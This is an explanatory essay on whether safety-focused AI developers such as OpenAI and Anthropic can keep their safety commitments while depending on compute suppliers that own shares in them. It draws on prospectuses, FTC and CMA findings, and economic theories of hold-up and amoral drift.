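# Whether safety-focused AI developers can stay independent of the companies that supply their compute

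## Why AI developers depend on outside compute, and what independence means

OpenAI and Anthropic train some of the most capable AI models, and both began with a promise to put safety ahead of profit. OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 as a for-profit company with a public mission. Training and running AI models takes enormous amounts of compute (chips, data centres and power), and both developers rent most of theirs from larger technology companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. These suppliers also own shares in the developers and sell AI models of their own. Can a developer still keep its promise when doing so costs its suppliers money?

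Suppose late testing shows that a developer's next model would give real help to someone attacking a power grid. The board wants to delay the release by six months, during which the model would have earned billions of dollars. The company that rents data centres to the developer owns about a seventh of the developer's shares, keeps a fee when customers buy the developer's models through its cloud service, and collects rent whether or not the new model is released. This supplier may never contact the board about the delay, but the directors can read the contracts, and the terms could still influence their decision.

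Amazon is in roughly this position with Anthropic. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4% when trading began in November 2026. The figures come from Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company must give investors before it sells shares to the public. Amazon and Google both rent chips to Anthropic, resell its Claude models and sell competing ones. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that such partners create conflicts of interest that are "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate".

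### Why donations and early sales could not pay for it

Developers pay for compute both to train models and to serve them to customers. Training occupies a large number of chips for weeks or months before the model earns anything. Serving the model, or inference, uses chips for every customer request, so its cost grows with use. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, puts Anthropic's compute cost at $5.6 billion for the second quarter of 2026, its largest operating expense.

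Donations fall far short of that. OpenAI's early backers pledged $1 billion to the nonprofit but had contributed only about $130 million by 2019, according to Founded's *Backed by Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank*. At Anthropic's 2026 spending rate of about $62 million a day, $130 million would last about two days. Training cost far less in 2019, so the comparison exaggerates how short of money OpenAI was at the time. Still, it was short enough to seek investors, and that year it set up a capped-profit company to attract them.

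Revenue looks like a better answer, at least by 2026. Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the same quarter, about two dollars for every dollar it spent on compute, and reported $17.0 billion for the third quarter. But the third-quarter figure was more than twelve times that of a year earlier. Data centres take years to plan and build, so somebody had to commit to this capacity while sales were a small fraction of their present size. The developer still has to sign for compute years ahead, but its own customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

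A developer with plenty of cash can still depend on its compute suppliers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the prospectus, calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand before it went public. The share sale brought in about $91.6 billion more. Even so, the company told investors that "the market for compute is intensely competitive" and that its suppliers might put their own needs first. Anthropic can afford chips, but it cannot get finished data centres that Amazon, Google or Microsoft would rather keep for themselves. For a company with this much cash, depending on suppliers for capacity probably matters more than depending on investors for money.

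Suppliers invest to gain a large customer and a share of its growth. *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* (Siegler, 2026) argues that they also gain a hedge in case their own models fall behind. Part of the money comes back to them as sales. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment: $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from the chip designer Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank. Alongside that deal, OpenAI enlarged its existing $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud division by $100 billion over eight years, twice what Amazon invested (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI raises 110 billion in largest ever private tech funding round*).

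The table shows who holds stakes in each developer. It includes Google DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, as the case where the supplier is also the owner. Anthropic's percentages come from the prospectus. OpenAI's come from press reports and change with each funding round. *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026) gives the stakes of Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that appoints OpenAI's board. Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI* cites a Financial Times estimate of Amazon's stake.

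| Developer | Main compute suppliers | Main outside or nonprofit shareholders | Suppliers that sell rival models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle, CoreWeave; Nvidia for chips | Microsoft (about 27%), OpenAI Foundation (about 26%), Amazon (roughly 5%), SoftBank, Nvidia | Microsoft, Amazon (Nova) |
| Anthropic | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX; Broadcom for chips and financing | Amazon (14.6%), Google (13.4%), with smaller holdings at Microsoft, Nvidia, Broadcom and others | Google (Gemini), Amazon (Nova), Microsoft, SpaceX (Grok) |
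| Google DeepMind | Google | Alphabet, Google's parent company, owns all of it | None outside the group |

More of Anthropic's suppliers became shareholders when it went public. In a private sale alongside the public offering, Anthropic sold about $26.0 billion of nonvoting stock to seven companies in its supply chain: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC (Anthropic, 2026).

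### Shares, votes and duties

A share is a claim on part of a company's value. Its holder receives a portion of any dividends, and of the price if somebody buys the company. Most shares also carry a vote, but a company's charter can separate the vote from the financial claim, and both developers rely on that separation.

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes Class N stock, which the company issues mainly to business partners. It carries the same financial rights as the Class A stock sold to the public, but no vote except where the law requires one. Class T stock has no financial value, but it lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elect a majority of the board. So Amazon and Google together own 28% of Anthropic but elect no directors. Similarly, Microsoft's stake in OpenAI is slightly larger than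 the OpenAI Foundation's, but only the Foundation appoints the board.

A body that holds the vote can still have a financial stake in the outcome. The OpenAI Foundation's interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). A safety decision that halved OpenAI's value would cost the nonprofit tens of billions of dollars that it could have spent on its charitable work. Anthropic's trustees would not face such a loss if a safety decision lowered Anthropic's value.

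A company's board of directors hires and fires the chief executive and approves the largest decisions. Directors have legal duties and do not take orders from whoever elected them. In an ordinary American company, they owe those duties to the company and its shareholders, which in practice means protecting the long-run value of the shares. Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public purpose named in the company's charter. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

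The duty to balance allows directors to hold back a profitable model but does not require them to. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this duty could lead some investors to pay less for the stock.

A cloud credit is a right to use a supplier's computers up to a certain value, which the supplier grants or sells in advance. A supplier can invest in a developer by giving it credits instead of cash, but the developer can spend them only with that supplier. Cash investments can carry a similar restriction. In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, an American competition regulator, opened a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. FTC staff found that the deals included large amounts of discounted compute, and that the developers had promised to spend a set part of the investment on the investor's cloud.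 One company defended the partnerships to the regulator, saying it believed that only a few players could get beyond the best existing models and that a cloud partner was an important means of staying ahead.

Under a take-or-pay commitment, the buyer owes a minimum sum whether or not it uses what it has ordered. Anthropic has promised Google at least about $121.3 billion between April 2026 and July 2033, "regardless of actual usage". Spread evenly, that would be about $1.4 billion a month, so Anthropic would owe Google more than $8 billion over a six-month delay to a new model. Its older models would still earn revenue during the delay, though, and Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, notes that Anthropic pays only as the supplier delivers the capacity.

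Formal control is the legal right to decide, such as the right to elect or remove directors. Practical control is the ability to determine what a company decides, whoever holds that right. Google has no formal control over Anthropic, but in April 2026 it promised the company up to $40 billion. *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) reports that $30 billion of this depends on milestones. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the contracts let Google tie that $30 billion to revenue targets. A developer that withholds a model gives up revenue and might miss a target, so Google could influence a safety decision through this clause. The clause alone is not evidence that Google has done so.

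Suppliers also depend on the developers. Bishop (2026) reports in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter that ended in September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue. Lichtenberg calculates that Amazon and Google had a paper gain of roughly $260 billion from Anthropic at its offering price. A supplier that cut off its developer would badly damage its own finances, so a threat to do so is hard to believe. But the same holdings give the supplier a strong reason to want the developer to grow quickly, and a board that slows down for safety is acting against that interest.

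### A three-part test

A developer is independent if the body charged with its mission can make a costly safety decision, keep it from being reversed, and survive it. At OpenAI, that body is the Foundation, with the board it appoints. At Anthropic, it is the trust, with the directors it elects.

A decision tests a developer's independence only if it means giving up something that shareholders, suppliers or staff badly want, such as a quarter's growth or a lead over a rival. Postponing a release for a week to fix an embarrassing fault is not a test, because any company will do that and a supplier will hardly notice.

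Making the decision requires legal authority, timely information and nerve. Trustees who hear about an alarming test result only after the launch have learned of it too late to use their authority. Directors who know in time may still decide that the company would lose too much if they acted.

The board's decision also has to hold. Suppose the board votes for a six-month delay, and within a week the chief executive persuades it to allow a release to a few million customers, described as a "limited preview". The delay has failed, even though every vote was lawful and nobody overruled the board. The test should therefore include practical control, because pressure that makes a board reverse itself counts as much as a formal veto.

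Survival means that a year after the decision, the directors who made it still have their seats and the developer still has the compute, cash and staff to keep working. Perhaps a safety-minded company ought to be willing to close rather than release something dangerous, but directors will be very slow to use a safeguard that destroys the company, and such a safeguard can work only once.

An outsider can largely answer the first part of the test from charters and contracts. The other two parts can be judged only from events, which are rare because a board can go for years without trying to stop anything. When there is no record of conflict, an outsider cannot tell whether the suppliers left the board alone or the directors learned not to propose what they could not carry through. A board can also pass the test and be wrong, because the test covers only who gets to settle a dispute. A supplier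 who objects to a pointless delay may have the better argument.

### Independence from whom

Compute suppliers are one of several sources of pressure on an AI developer, and a structure that limits their influence can increase someone else's. At Anthropic, a company organised by the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the general vote, so no coalition of other shareholders can win a general vote against the founders. The share also strengthens the founders' position relative to the trust. Mowshowitz concludes that founders and employees together can overrule the trustees. A developer may therefore be quite independent of Amazon while the body meant to protect its mission depends heavily on the founders' goodwill.

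Employees have leverage even without votes because they can leave for a competitor. Many own shares, so they may oppose a costly safety decision that lowers the value of their savings. They may also push for more caution and resign if they think the company is not careful enough.

Public shareholders are a newer source of pressure. Anthropic's public shareholders have one vote per Class A share and cannot outvote the founders, but they can sell their shares. If the share price falls, raising money and keeping staff become more expensive.

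Governments differ from all of these because they can compel companies to act. The FTC used its legal powers to obtain contract terms that the companies had kept private, and other authorities can forbid a release or become a customer too large to refuse. It would be strange to want a company that may build something dangerous to be completely independent of government. A law that required every developer to delay a hazardous model would even make the board's decision easier, since the company's rivals would have to wait too.

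## How a compute supplier can influence a developer

Amazon, Google and Microsoft elect no directors at Anthropic or OpenAI, but they can still influence what these developers decide.

Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole showed one way this happens in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). In their model, a boss has formal authority over a subordinate, meaning the right to choose among several projects. Some of the projects would be disastrous, so neither person will pick one blindly, and each works to find out which are good. If the boss finds out, the boss picks the project that suits the boss best. If only the subordinate finds out, the subordinate recommends a personal favourite, and the boss approves it because a recommended project is usually better than none. The subordinate has then effectively made the decision, which Aghion and Tirole call real authority. If the boss finds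 out 30% of the time and the subordinate 80%, the subordinate decides in 56% of cases (80% × 70%).

A developer's board is in a similar position when a supplier knows something the directors do not. If the directors ask whether a six-month delay would lose the company its place in the queue for new chips, only the supplier can answer, and directors who cannot check the answer will probably act on it. A supplier can also gain practical control by making a decision expensive, though the model does not include this.

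### What regulators could see

Most contracts between suppliers and developers are secret, but the FTC can order companies to answer questions and hand over documents without accusing them of anything. It sent such orders to Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to study the three partnerships between these suppliers and developers, and the companies supplied material until September 2024. The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) found that the suppliers held significant equity in the developers and rights to a share of their revenue. To varying degrees, the suppliers also had rights to advise the developer, receive preferential treatment and see its technical and financial information.

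Staff removed names, sums and parts of quotations to protect trade secrets, so many findings concern "at least one" partnership, and readers often cannot tell which company held which right. Staff also gave no opinion on whether anyone had broken the law. The study is therefore good evidence that certain terms existed, but weaker evidence of how often the suppliers used them.

All five commissioners voted to publish the study, but they disagreed about its discussion of possible harm to competition. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said in the agency's announcement that such partnerships can lock developers in and reveal sensitive information. Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, welcomed the new detail about the deals but dissented from the section on their possible effects. She also suggested that the FTC might look at whether agreements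 between such companies restrict free speech. Andrew Ferguson joined her statement and issued his own, which she joined.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviews mergers, examined one of the partnerships more closely and read internal documents from both companies. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) also has many redactions, but readers know which companies it describes.

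### Consultation, vetoes and exclusivity

A right of consultation lets the supplier give its views before the developer acts. The CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision* on Amazon and Anthropic lists a right for Amazon to advise Anthropic on significant business issues. Amazon must also hear first about any possible change of control, so that it can make a counteroffer. FTC staff found at least one partnership in which the supplier received advance notice of important decisions. If such a clause covers a delayed release, the board has to tell the supplier before announcing the delay, which gives the supplier time to lobby the chief executive. The board can still delay the release if the supplier objects.

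A veto gives the supplier more influence because the developer needs its agreement to act. Microsoft's vetoes at OpenAI mostly protected its financial investment, but even a narrow veto can give a supplier leverage in a wider negotiation. OpenAI told the CMA that Microsoft had an incentive to use its position over OpenAI's planned restructuring to gain influence elsewhere. The CMA redacted the details, but thought that the way Microsoft may have used its veto was consistent with a high degree of influence. A developer would not normally need an investor's consent to withhold a model, but the veto becomes a problem for safety if the developer also wants to restructure in the same year, because the supplier could use it as leverage over the model's release.

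An exclusivity agreement commits a developer to one supplier's cloud. The developer can no longer use the threat of switching suppliers as leverage in a dispute, and it may lose business. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive compute supplier for several years. The CMA found that Microsoft's control of compute had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with some companies that used other clouds, though the published decision omits what Microsoft did.

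Some contracts require parity instead. In at least one partnership in the FTC study, the developer could not release a new model on its own service before offering it on the supplier's cloud. A developer might want to try a risky model first on its own platform, where it can watch users closely and switch the model off, but a parity clause could oblige it to either offer the model to the supplier's customers at the same time or withhold it from everyone.

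Exclusivity is hard to maintain when the supplier cannot meet demand. OpenAI's need for compute grew so quickly that Microsoft agreed to let it build more capacity with other companies. In January 2025 Microsoft announced that it had exchanged exclusivity over most new capacity for a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer it the business first.

### Capacity and money

A supplier can hurt a developer without cutting it off. It can deliver a cluster of chips a month late, or fill another customer's order first, and blame a shortage. That excuse would have been easy to believe, and often true, in late 2023, when developers waited months to rent AI chips from the large cloud companies, and in July 2024, when Microsoft told investors that it was short of AI capacity.

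The developer loses training time while its rivals carry on. Losing a sole supplier altogether would be far worse. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter published in the Harvard Law Review, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a 2023 interview that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut it off from its servers.

Contractual delivery dates limit how much a supplier can pressure a developer. So does the supplier's wish to keep other customers, who might fear the same treatment. The CMA concluded that control of compute gave Microsoft a means to put "significant pressure" on OpenAI, but it redacted most of its examples. Neither regulator's published text describes a supplier withholding chips to punish a developer for a decision.

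Investment can come with conditions too, like the revenue targets that Google may attach to most of the investment it promised Anthropic in April 2026. FTC staff pointed out that a developer may have to stay with a supplier's cloud to receive further investment. A developer that breaks with its supplier keeps the money it has already received but loses any that was still due.

How much this hurts a developer depends on who else will invest. In October 2024, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from a group that included Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Nvidia. Microsoft also invested, but the CMA still counted the round as a limit on Microsoft's influence because it showed that OpenAI could raise large sums from others.

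### Information and staff

Suppliers learn a lot about the developers they serve. One supplier in the FTC study saw a developer's weekly revenue trends, and at least one contract required the developer to share financial and performance information. One document described a partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball" into what AI infrastructure would need. At least one partnership also let the companies place engineers in each other's teams, and one company called these engineers "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge.

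A supplier that knows how much cash a developer has and which chips it will need next can negotiate better terms for itself. The supplier may also come to need the developer less. One supplier planned to train its own models on the outputs of its partner's models. In November 2023, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that Microsoft could continue the joint work if OpenAI disappeared: "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data".

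However, technical knowledge becomes outdated quickly in this field, and developers receive benefits in return, such as engineering support and chips designed around their models. FTC staff described the harm to developers as possible and did not try to measure it.

A supplier can also hire the developer's staff. Microsoft offered to employ OpenAI's staff during the board crisis of November 2023. In 2024 Microsoft, Amazon and Google recruited the chief executives of three smaller AI companies, Inflection, Adept and Character.ai respectively, as part of wider deals. A developer can rent similar chips from another supplier, but few people have the skills to replace a research team, and departing researchers take their knowledge to a competitor.

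A supplier can hire a developer's staff only if they want to go, and those who own shares in the developer may lose money if their leaving damages it. A supplier that takes on a whole team may also face a merger review, as Microsoft did in the UK after hiring staff from Inflection.

### Why contracts leave a gap

Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart's *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986) and Hart and John Moore's *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990) explain why a developer cannot protect itself from this influence by writing a better contract. Both papers start from the fact that no contract can cover everything. When something happens that the contract does not mention, the owner of an asset decides how to use it. The owner can also stop others from using it, and so has power over anyone whose work depends on it.

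The danger grows once one side has spent money that pays off only within the relationship. Suppose a developer could spend $200 million rewriting its software for one supplier's chips. The new software would be worth $300 million to the two companies together, for a joint gain of $100 million, and nothing with any other supplier. But once the developer has spent the money, the supplier can reopen the terms. If they then split the $300 million equally, the developer receives $150 million and ends up $50 million worse off. Economists call this hold-up. A developer that expects it will not rewrite the software, and both companies lose the gain.

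OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, and FTC staff inferred from its public code that the move was still under way 17 months later. At the time of the study, Amazon and Google offered the chips they had designed only through their own clouds, so a developer using those chips would have had to replace them if it changed clouds.

A long contract can fix the price and number of chips for years, which removes the simplest kind of hold-up. It is much harder to write down how a supplier must behave if the developer postpones its best model after a worrying test. Unless the contract covers that case, the supplier can choose whether to keep the developer's place in the queue for the next generation of chips and whether to invest again on the same terms.

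The supplier buying the developer does not solve the problem either. The two no longer need to negotiate over chips, but the developer's managers lose control of the assets that gave them bargaining power. In Grossman and Hart's model, this also weakens the managers' reason to invest in the business. Google DeepMind is in this position.

### What it costs to defy a supplier

A board can estimate what it risks by making a decision that its supplier opposes. If the supplier responds by ending the relationship, the cost is:

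*margin lost per month × months needed to replace the capacity + forfeited financing*

A hypothetical developer rents all its compute from one supplier and earns $1 billion a month after the cost of serving customers. Finding equal capacity elsewhere and adapting its software would take 12 months. The supplier has also yet to pay $10 billion of investment it promised. If the supplier cut it off, the developer would lose $12 billion in earnings over those 12 months and the $10 billion investment, for a total of $22 billion.

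If a second supplier provides half the capacity, the cost falls to $13 billion. The developer loses only half its margin, and it might replace the lost capacity in six months because its software already runs on the second supplier's machines. If the second supplier had also promised half of the financing, the cost would fall to $8 billion. All figures in the table are invented.

| Situation | Margin lost per month | Months to replace | Forfeited financing | Cost of defiance |
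|---|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier | $1.0 billion | 12 | $10 billion | $22 billion |
| Two suppliers, all financing from the first | $0.5 billion | 6 | $10 billion | $13 billion |
| Two suppliers, financing shared | $0.5 billion | 6 | $5 billion | $8 billion |
| Two suppliers, financing shared, no spare capacity at the second | $0.5 billion | 12 | $5 billion | $11 billion |
| Two suppliers, both of which end the relationship | $1.0 billion | 12 | $10 billion | $22 billion |

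The last two rows matter for Anthropic, which has several suppliers. A second supplier helps less when chips are scarce, and doesn't help at all if it objects to the same decision. Amazon and Google compete with each other, but both own Anthropic shares and gain when it grows, so they might well both dislike a delay that slowed its growth.

The formula is crude because capacity would come back gradually, which makes the true cost lower, and some customers would never return, which makes it higher. The supplier may also do nothing. If the directors think there is a 5% chance of a cut-off, the expected cost is $1.1 billion with one supplier and $0.4 billion with two that share the financing. They would add this to the revenue they would lose from the delay itself. For most decisions, the likelihood of retaliation therefore matters as much as the damage it would do, and that likelihood depends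 on what the supplier stands to lose.

### What the supplier would lose

Suppose the supplier in the example owns 15% of the developer, which investors value at $500 billion. If a cut-off reduced that value by a fifth, the supplier would lose $15 billion on its shares, as well as rent. That is a very high price for punishing a six-month delay. Delivering one batch of chips three weeks late would cost the supplier little, so the developer's board probably has more reason to worry about minor obstruction than about a cut-off.

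Real suppliers have similar reasons for restraint. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* notes that Microsoft's share price fell when news broke in November 2023 that OpenAI's board had dismissed Altman. One supplier in the FTC study wrote that if it waited for its own models to mature, it might miss the chance to learn how to build such products. Another wanted to keep a leading developer from training only on a competitor's chips.

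Suppliers also make investments that pay off only within the relationship. Microsoft built a supercomputer in 2020 specifically to train OpenAI's models, and FTC staff thought that other developers might find it difficult to adapt their models to its design. Hold-up can therefore work in both directions, since a developer that is its supplier's most important customer can ask for better terms once the data centre is half built.

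This mutual dependence may not last. One supplier in the FTC study described its partnership as a bridge until its own model became competitive. Another noted that if its partner defaulted, it could sell the capacity to other customers or use it internally. A supplier with a good model of its own and other customers waiting for its chips would have less to lose from a dispute with the developer, although any shares it held in the developer would still fall in value.

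### Influence short of control

British merger law distinguishes three levels of control. The lowest, material influence, is the ability to affect a company's commercial policy significantly, for instance by vetoing proposals. The next, de facto control, is the ability to determine that policy. The highest, a controlling interest, is outright legal control. The Competition and Markets Authority can review a deal that brings a company to one of these levels or moves it up to the next. It considers supply contracts and financing as well as votes, and asks whether they make one company dependent on the other.

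Microsoft accepted that it had been able to influence OpenAI materially since 2019. When the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened its inquiry in December 2023, it was too late to review Microsoft's acquisition of that influence, so the CMA could intervene only if Microsoft had since gained de facto control. In March 2025, the CMA decided that Microsoft had not gained such control but did have "a high degree of material influence" over OpenAI.

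The evidence that Microsoft influenced OpenAI's business decisions is mixed. In early 2023 OpenAI asked Microsoft about a proposed collaboration with a software company that competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. But Microsoft seems to have been content with a deal between OpenAI and Apple. OpenAI also found new investors and launched ChatGPT Enterprise, which Microsoft told the CMA was aimed directly at its own business customers.

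OpenAI at first told the inquiry that Microsoft had neither material influence nor control over it, but its evidence later changed. In September 2024 it described Microsoft's position in relation to five critical inputs and gave examples of how Microsoft had used them as leverage. The two companies were changing their compute arrangements around that time, so OpenAI may have had a reason to emphasise Microsoft's power, while Microsoft had a reason to play it down. The CMA's review of internal documents is more useful than either company's account.

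OpenAI also told the CMA that it alone decides which models to develop and how to divide its resources between research, safety work and products. The published examples do not contradict this, since they show Microsoft influencing only commercial decisions about business partners, funding and compute. However, the redactions make it impossible to rule out that Microsoft also influenced a safety decision.

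The CMA relied heavily on recent changes that had made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft for compute, so it might have found the case harder a year earlier. TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* reports that critics suspected government pressure on regulators to promote economic growth had also influenced the decision.

The CMA reached a clearer decision on Google in November 2024. *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) found that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic. According to TechRepublic's *CMA Clears Alphabet-Anthropic Deal of Competition Risks*, Google held nonvoting shares and convertible debt (loans that can turn into shares), supplied compute, distributed Anthropic's models and gave advice on key decisions. The law firm Weil notes that the CMA concentrated on the compute and distribution agreements,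 neither of which was exclusive. Anthropic could therefore buy compute from other companies, which OpenAI could not do for years.

The CMA considered that Amazon's consultation rights could in principle contribute to material influence over Anthropic. But a deal must also pass one of two size tests, and this one passed neither, because Anthropic's UK turnover was below £70 million and the two companies together supplied less than a quarter of any relevant product or service. The regulator therefore "did not need to reach a conclusion" on Amazon's influence, as quoted in The Independent's *Competition regulator clears Amazon’s partnership with AI firm Anthropic*.

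Both Anthropic decisions are now out of date. Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion in a single quarter, so its UK revenue has almost certainly passed £70 million a year. Google has also promised Anthropic much more money since the CMA cleared their partnership, so the 2024 finding is weak evidence about Google's influence in 2026.

### Amoral drift

A company's priorities can also change without any threat or veto. Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales called this amoral drift in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017). They imagined a listed company that gives up some profit to avoid polluting. A bidder offers to buy the shares at a premium, planning to earn more by polluting. Many shareholders would prefer the company to stay clean, but each owns too few shares to affect the outcome, so each takes the premium. Directors who want to keep their jobs foresee this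 and start polluting before any bidder appears.

Hart and Zingales suggested protecting such a company by moving power from its shareholders to its board or a controlling owner. OpenAI and Anthropic did much the same. Shortly after the OpenAI board crisis, Harvard law professor Tallarita applied the idea of amoral drift to AI companies in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023). Tallarita doubted that any board could be relied on to contain a catastrophic risk, and concluded that governments would have to do it, as reported in *Avoiding AI catastrophe is 'beyond corporate governance'* (Hinks, 2023).

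*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that the two developers defended themselves against ordinary shareholders, then gave large stakes to their suppliers and employees. The chapter calls these groups "superstakeholders" because they want profit as much as any shareholder does and also provide something the company cannot work without. If a supplier with shares dislikes a safety decision, it can complain or sell like any other shareholder, but it also controls the developer's supply of chips.

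The chapter presents its account of what happened at OpenAI as speculation, and drift of this kind is hard to prove. A developer that releases models faster than its founders once intended may have given in to commercial pressure, or it may have learned that the models are less dangerous than the founders feared. The chapter also predates Anthropic's share sale, which gave the company scattered public shareholders like those in Hart and Zingales's original model. However, the founders' majority of the general vote makes a hostile takeover very unlikely.

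Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, worry about the opposite problem, that investors also need protection from the board. They argue that OpenAI and Anthropic raise money from people who want profit, then let self-appointed guardians decide how much of it to sacrifice. This concern could explain why Anthropic adopted what they call a "kill switch", a rule that lets a large enough majority of investors remove the guardians.

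## OpenAI's capped-profit company

While OpenAI was only a nonprofit, it had no shares for a supplier to buy. By 2018 the board could see that the cost of compute was growing beyond what donors would give, according to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took more than 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1 had two years earlier.

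Before it had investors, OpenAI moved between suppliers fairly easily. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 court documents and found that in 2016 OpenAI was using Amazon's cloud under a deal that gave it $50 million of compute for $10 million. It then left for Microsoft, which Altman said had agreed to donate $50 million of compute over three years. In 2017 OpenAI wanted 10,000 servers to train a system that could play the video game Dota 2. A Microsoft executive called the cost a "non-starter", and OpenAI took the project to Google.

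These documents come from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who accused the company of betraying its nonprofit mission. Musk lost (University of Western Australia, *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*). The emails are good evidence of what executives wrote, but they may give a lopsided picture of the relationship because Musk's lawyers chose many of the exhibits.

### Why the nonprofit took on investors

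In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI says its "primary fiduciary duty" is to humanity. It expects to need "substantial resources", and promises to minimise conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders. If another safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI commits to stop competing with that project and help it, which would probably go against an ordinary investor's interests.

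In March 2019 the nonprofit created OpenAI LP, a company that could take investors' money. OpenAI (2019) said that it would have to spend billions of dollars on cloud computing, staff and supercomputers, and that no existing legal structure struck the right balance between raising capital and serving the mission. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a limit, and anything above it belonged to the nonprofit.

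### Who controlled the company

OpenAI LP was a limited partnership. The nonprofit was the general partner, which is in charge, and investors and employees were limited partners, who have a financial interest but much less say. The nonprofit's board therefore controlled the company that employed most of the staff and built the models. Fortune (2024) described a later, longer chain in which the nonprofit controlled a for-profit arm, which controlled a holding company, which controlled another for-profit company.

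OpenAI warned investors that the company might never make a profit, in a large purple box at the start of the paperwork they signed. A version of the warning appears in OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), the agreement for one of the group's holding entities. Under that version, the duty to the mission and the Charter's principles "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit", and the company could reinvest all its cash without owing investors anything.

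The warning made it much harder for an investor to sue if the board delayed a model, but it gave no protection if an investor that also supplied the compute declined to invest more.

OpenAI also allowed only a minority of its directors to hold stakes in the partnership, and only directors without stakes could vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, for example on payouts. These rules did not cover directors' other ties. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, joined the nonprofit's board while his charitable foundation invested in the partnership, and he also sits on Microsoft's board.

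### How the cap worked

OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. When OpenAI announced the structure, TechCrunch gave the example of a $10 million investment, which could return at most $1 billion. If that investment would otherwise have paid $1.5 billion, the nonprofit would get the remaining $500 million.

The cap makes no difference until the company is worth an enormous amount. Suppose $10 million buys 1% of a company worth $1 billion. The stake reaches $1 billion only when the company is worth $100 billion. Later investors usually dilute earlier ones, which pushes the point further away. If dilution halves the stake to 0.5%, the company must be worth $200 billion. Roughly:

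*value at which the cap binds = value at entry × cap multiple ÷ fraction of the stake left after dilution*

The figures in the table are invented, and they treat each stake as a simple percentage of the company.

| Company's value when the investor enters | Cap | Fraction of stake left | Value at which the cap binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 100 times | All | $100 billion |
| $1 billion | 100 times | Half | $200 billion |
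| $3 billion | 100 times | Half | $600 billion |
| $30 billion | 7 times | All | $210 billion |

As the last row shows, a much lower multiple can still produce a very high threshold if the investor enters late. OpenAI negotiated the cap with each investor and expected the multiple to fall in later rounds, which it did. But the company's value was also rising, so a lower multiple was not necessarily a tighter limit.

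Microsoft did not invest in the first round, and OpenAI would not disclose Microsoft's cap when Fortune (2019) asked. *Who's getting the better deal in Microsoft's $10 billion tie-up* (Kahn, 2023) reported a figure of $92 billion, which evidence at the Musk trial confirmed in 2026. Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 gave that sum as the target return on investments of about $13 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). The target was about seven times the amount invested.

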